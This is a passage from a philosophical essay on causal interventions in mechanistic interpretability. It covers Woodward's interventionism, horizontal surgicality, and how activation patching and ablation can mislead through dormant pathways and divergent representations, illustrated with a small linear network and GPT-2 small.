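In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that some arguments against higher-level causes rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. For example, no experiment can change the average activation of a group of neurons while holding every neuron's activation fixed, but this does not show that the average has no effects. A later version of the theory accepts interventions that change a whole and its parts together, provided the whole depends on the parts non-causally, as an average depends on the values averaged. Researchers must already know the parts to decide whether such an intervention is legitimate, so this version cannot help find them.

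### Horizontal surgicality

*Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, 2020) proposes restricting interventions as a remedy. It accepts that an intervention will change both the whole and something below it, but requires the intervention to be horizontally surgical. An intervention on a part meets this requirement if any changes in the part and the whole happen at the same time, and if it directly changes at most one activity at each level below the whole.

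They prove that if such an intervention changes both the part and the whole, the part is a constituent. If it were not, some true constituent at the same level would have to change at the same moment, because the whole cannot change without one. Simultaneous changes cannot cause each other, so the intervention must have directly changed both the part and that constituent, which are two activities at one level, contrary to the assumption.

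One illustration is a needle that disturbs a rat's hippocampus and changes both its map of a maze and the oxygen level in a nearby blood vessel. The map is made up of neurons firing, and the oxygen level is not part of it. If the oxygen level changes at the same moment as the map, the needle must also have changed the firing directly, so the intervention was not horizontally surgical.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that every change in the whole involves a constituent at every lower level and that simultaneous changes are never causally related. No intervention tests either assumption. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that suitable interventions may not exist for every constituent, just as nobody can move the moon without affecting the tides in some other way.

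Redundancy also makes it difficult to change one factor alone. If either of two kidneys can regulate the blood by itself, disabling one changes nothing at the level of the whole, and disabling both breaks the limit of one change per level. An experimenter would have to remove one kidney first and then intervene on the other, much as Gong and colleagues remove the name mover heads before scoring the backup heads.

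For neural networks, the most serious objection concerns what counts as one part. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that researchers already know which activities are genuine units and which are arbitrary combinations. Changing one neuron is surgical if neurons are the parts, but if the parts are directions in activation space, it alters every direction in which that neuron has a nonzero weight.

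Baumgartner and Casini defend the No De-Coupling theory in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) against a newer proposal by Craver and two colleagues, *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). The newer proposal treats constituents as whatever lies causally between a mechanism's input and its output. On that view, an intervention on the whole is an intervention on its input, so it is not fat-handed.

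The new proposal has trouble with parts that enable a process without participating in it. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal axle in place affects how the bicycle moves, but pedalling does not change the bracket. Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a constituent. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it does not lie causally between pedalling and moving, and that if every such condition counted as a constituent, gravity would too. A base model's weights are like the bracket. No prompt changes them, so an experiment that only varies prompts and traces what changes will miss them, however much the output depends on them.

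### Setting an activation exactly

Neural networks seem ideal for all of these tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can intervene at any point in a network with arbitrary precision and repeat the experiment perfectly. Millière and Buckner apply Woodward's account directly in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* and treat ablation as the simplest intervention.

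Ablating head 9.9 of GPT-2 small meets the four conditions if the variable is the head's output. The inserted vector overrides whatever the head computed and enters the network only at that point, and every component that does not depend on the head keeps its value. Self-repair does not make an intervention fat-handed, because the backup heads that respond lie on the path from the ablated head to the logits, and the conditions allow components on that path to change.

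The logits come later in the computation than the head, and a researcher can set either one without setting the other, so the head is not a part of the logits. The argument about wholes and parts therefore does not count against the claim that a head affects the logits. It does apply to claims that relate a neuron to a feature spread across many neurons, or a head to the activity of a circuit that includes it.

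The variable that a researcher can set may not be the one in question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the relevant variables are generally not neurons or parameters, and that researchers have to posit and discover them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise note that neurons and heads often don't match functional roles, and they doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Ablating head 9.9 to measure how much name copying contributes is fat-handed, because it also removes the head's other functions, which may affect the output by other routes.

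An exact intervention that meets all four of Woodward's conditions can still put later layers in a state that no input produces, because none of the conditions requires the inserted value to be one that X would ever take. Hybrid models and Li and Janson's spoofing have already suggested that this can happen. In such cases, the measured effect is real, but it may reveal little about how the network works without intervention. Millière and Buckner therefore require that changes in behaviour "should not be explainable by mere perturbations from the training set".

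### Dormant pathways

Because units and functions don't match up neatly, researchers often patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the layer alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use.

A small linear network, like those they use as illustrations, shows how. It stores an input number x in three hidden units as (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit carries x but does not affect the output. Changing the second unit would change the output strongly, but that unit is zero for every x. In the table, the network runs on x = 1 and receives activations from a run on x = 3.

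| Patched from the other run | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching the whole of the first two units leaves the output unchanged, but patching one direction within them changes it from 1 to 3. The two runs differ along that direction because the first unit differs between them. The patch adds half of that difference to each unit, so the second unit rises to 1, a value it doesn't take on any input. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the first two units carry x to the output, when only the third unit does.

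Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, patching one direction changed the model's preference between the names, even though patching the layer's whole activation had almost no effect. A direction in the residual stream passed their checks, so they do not reject the method itself.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because explanations that everyone would accept can also meet the definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

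The small network supports the objection to the definition. The direction of the third unit is a sum of two perpendicular parts:

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

The activation along (1, −1, 2) varies with x but does not affect the output. The activation along (−1, 1, 1) is zero on every input but would affect the output if it changed. The third unit also combines a direction of each kind, even though it is the only unit that carries x to the output. Decomposing a direction this way therefore cannot identify an illusion by itself.

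One could instead check whether each unit takes a value that is normal for it. Patching the third unit sets it to 3, which is normal, but the misleading patch sets the second unit to 1, which is not. This check assumes that the three units are the real parts of the network, which patching directions was meant to avoid assuming. Comparing the patch with a patch of the whole layer can give a useful warning without that assumption, but it is not conclusive, because other signals in the layer could cancel the effect of a genuine signal.

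### Divergent representations

Even patching the third unit leaves the network in an unusual state, because the first and third units are equal on every real input but are 1 and 3 after the patch. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2026) shows, both theoretically and in experiments, that common interventions often push activations away from the distribution a model produces naturally.

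Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour under study, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. In the small network, setting the first unit to 3 and leaving the third at 1 is harmless because nothing uses the first unit's value, but raising the second unit to 1 is pernicious.

A divergence can also look harmless in one test but affect the result in another. Suppose a larger version of the small network had a later component that compared the first and third units, but only on French text. Patching the third unit would give the expected result on every English prompt but an unexplained error on French ones. Showing that a divergence is harmless therefore requires knowing what later layers do with it on all the inputs the conclusion is meant to cover.

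Grant and colleagues train interventions with an added loss term that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones, and the interventions remained useful for interpretation. This makes pernicious divergence less likely but cannot exclude it, since even a small shift may be enough to cross a threshold in a later layer. Distance from the natural distribution is a reason to check a result, but not proof that the result is wrong.

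### When the question has no answer

An attention head depends on activations from the rest of the network, which makes its contribution harder, but not impossible, to isolate. A researcher can set the head's output and the rest of the network's state in every combination, so the head's effect is well defined once that state is specified. If the two interact, their joint effect is harder to divide between them, but every effect used in the calculation is still well defined.

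Training makes an adapter depend on its base model, so it is easy to confuse the question of what the adapter adds to that model with the question of what it would do with no base model. The first has a definite answer, but the second is harder to interpret. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy help show why. We can use physics to work out how the tides would change if only the moon's position changed, even if no physical process could move the moon that way. By contrast, nobody has a coherent idea of what changing a raven into a lizard would involve, so there is no fact about what the change would cause.

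The adapter's response to a vector x is BAx, which is defined for every x, whatever produced it. But the text that the adapter would write without a base model is undefined, because there is no embedding to supply x and no output matrix to turn the result into scores. If that text is assigned a value of zero, the zero is a stipulation that no experiment could replace with a measurement.

When functions share weights, whether an intervention can change one of them alone depends on the functions. For example, the two functions of the matrix [3 1; 1 3] each have a well-defined contribution, because a researcher can scale the matrix's two rank-one pieces independently.

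When three features share two dimensions at 120°, their directions add up to zero, and so do the projections of any vector onto them. No projection can change while the other two stay fixed, so the effect of such a change in that layer is undefined. Setting two projections to 1, for example, forces the third to −2. A ReLU turns the −2 into zero, but the vector required is twice as long as any that the features produce when each is either absent or present with strength 1. Setting all three projections to 1 is impossible. A researcher can still vary the features one at a time in the input, which measures their effects on the whole network, or study the two-dimensional space they share as one unit.

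The same applies to a feature and the neurons whose activations define it. The feature cannot change while those neurons stay fixed, so researchers cannot measure how much it contributes beyond them. They can instead ask which neurons make it up, and whether different patterns of activation with the same feature value have the same effect on the output. Woodward requires this consistency of effect before a higher-level variable can count as a cause. Temperature generally meets the requirement, because nearly all arrangements of gas molecules with the same temperature have the same effect on pressure. The value of x in the first and third hidden units of the small network does not meet it if "set to 3" can mean setting either unit, because one choice gives an output of 1 and the other gives 3.
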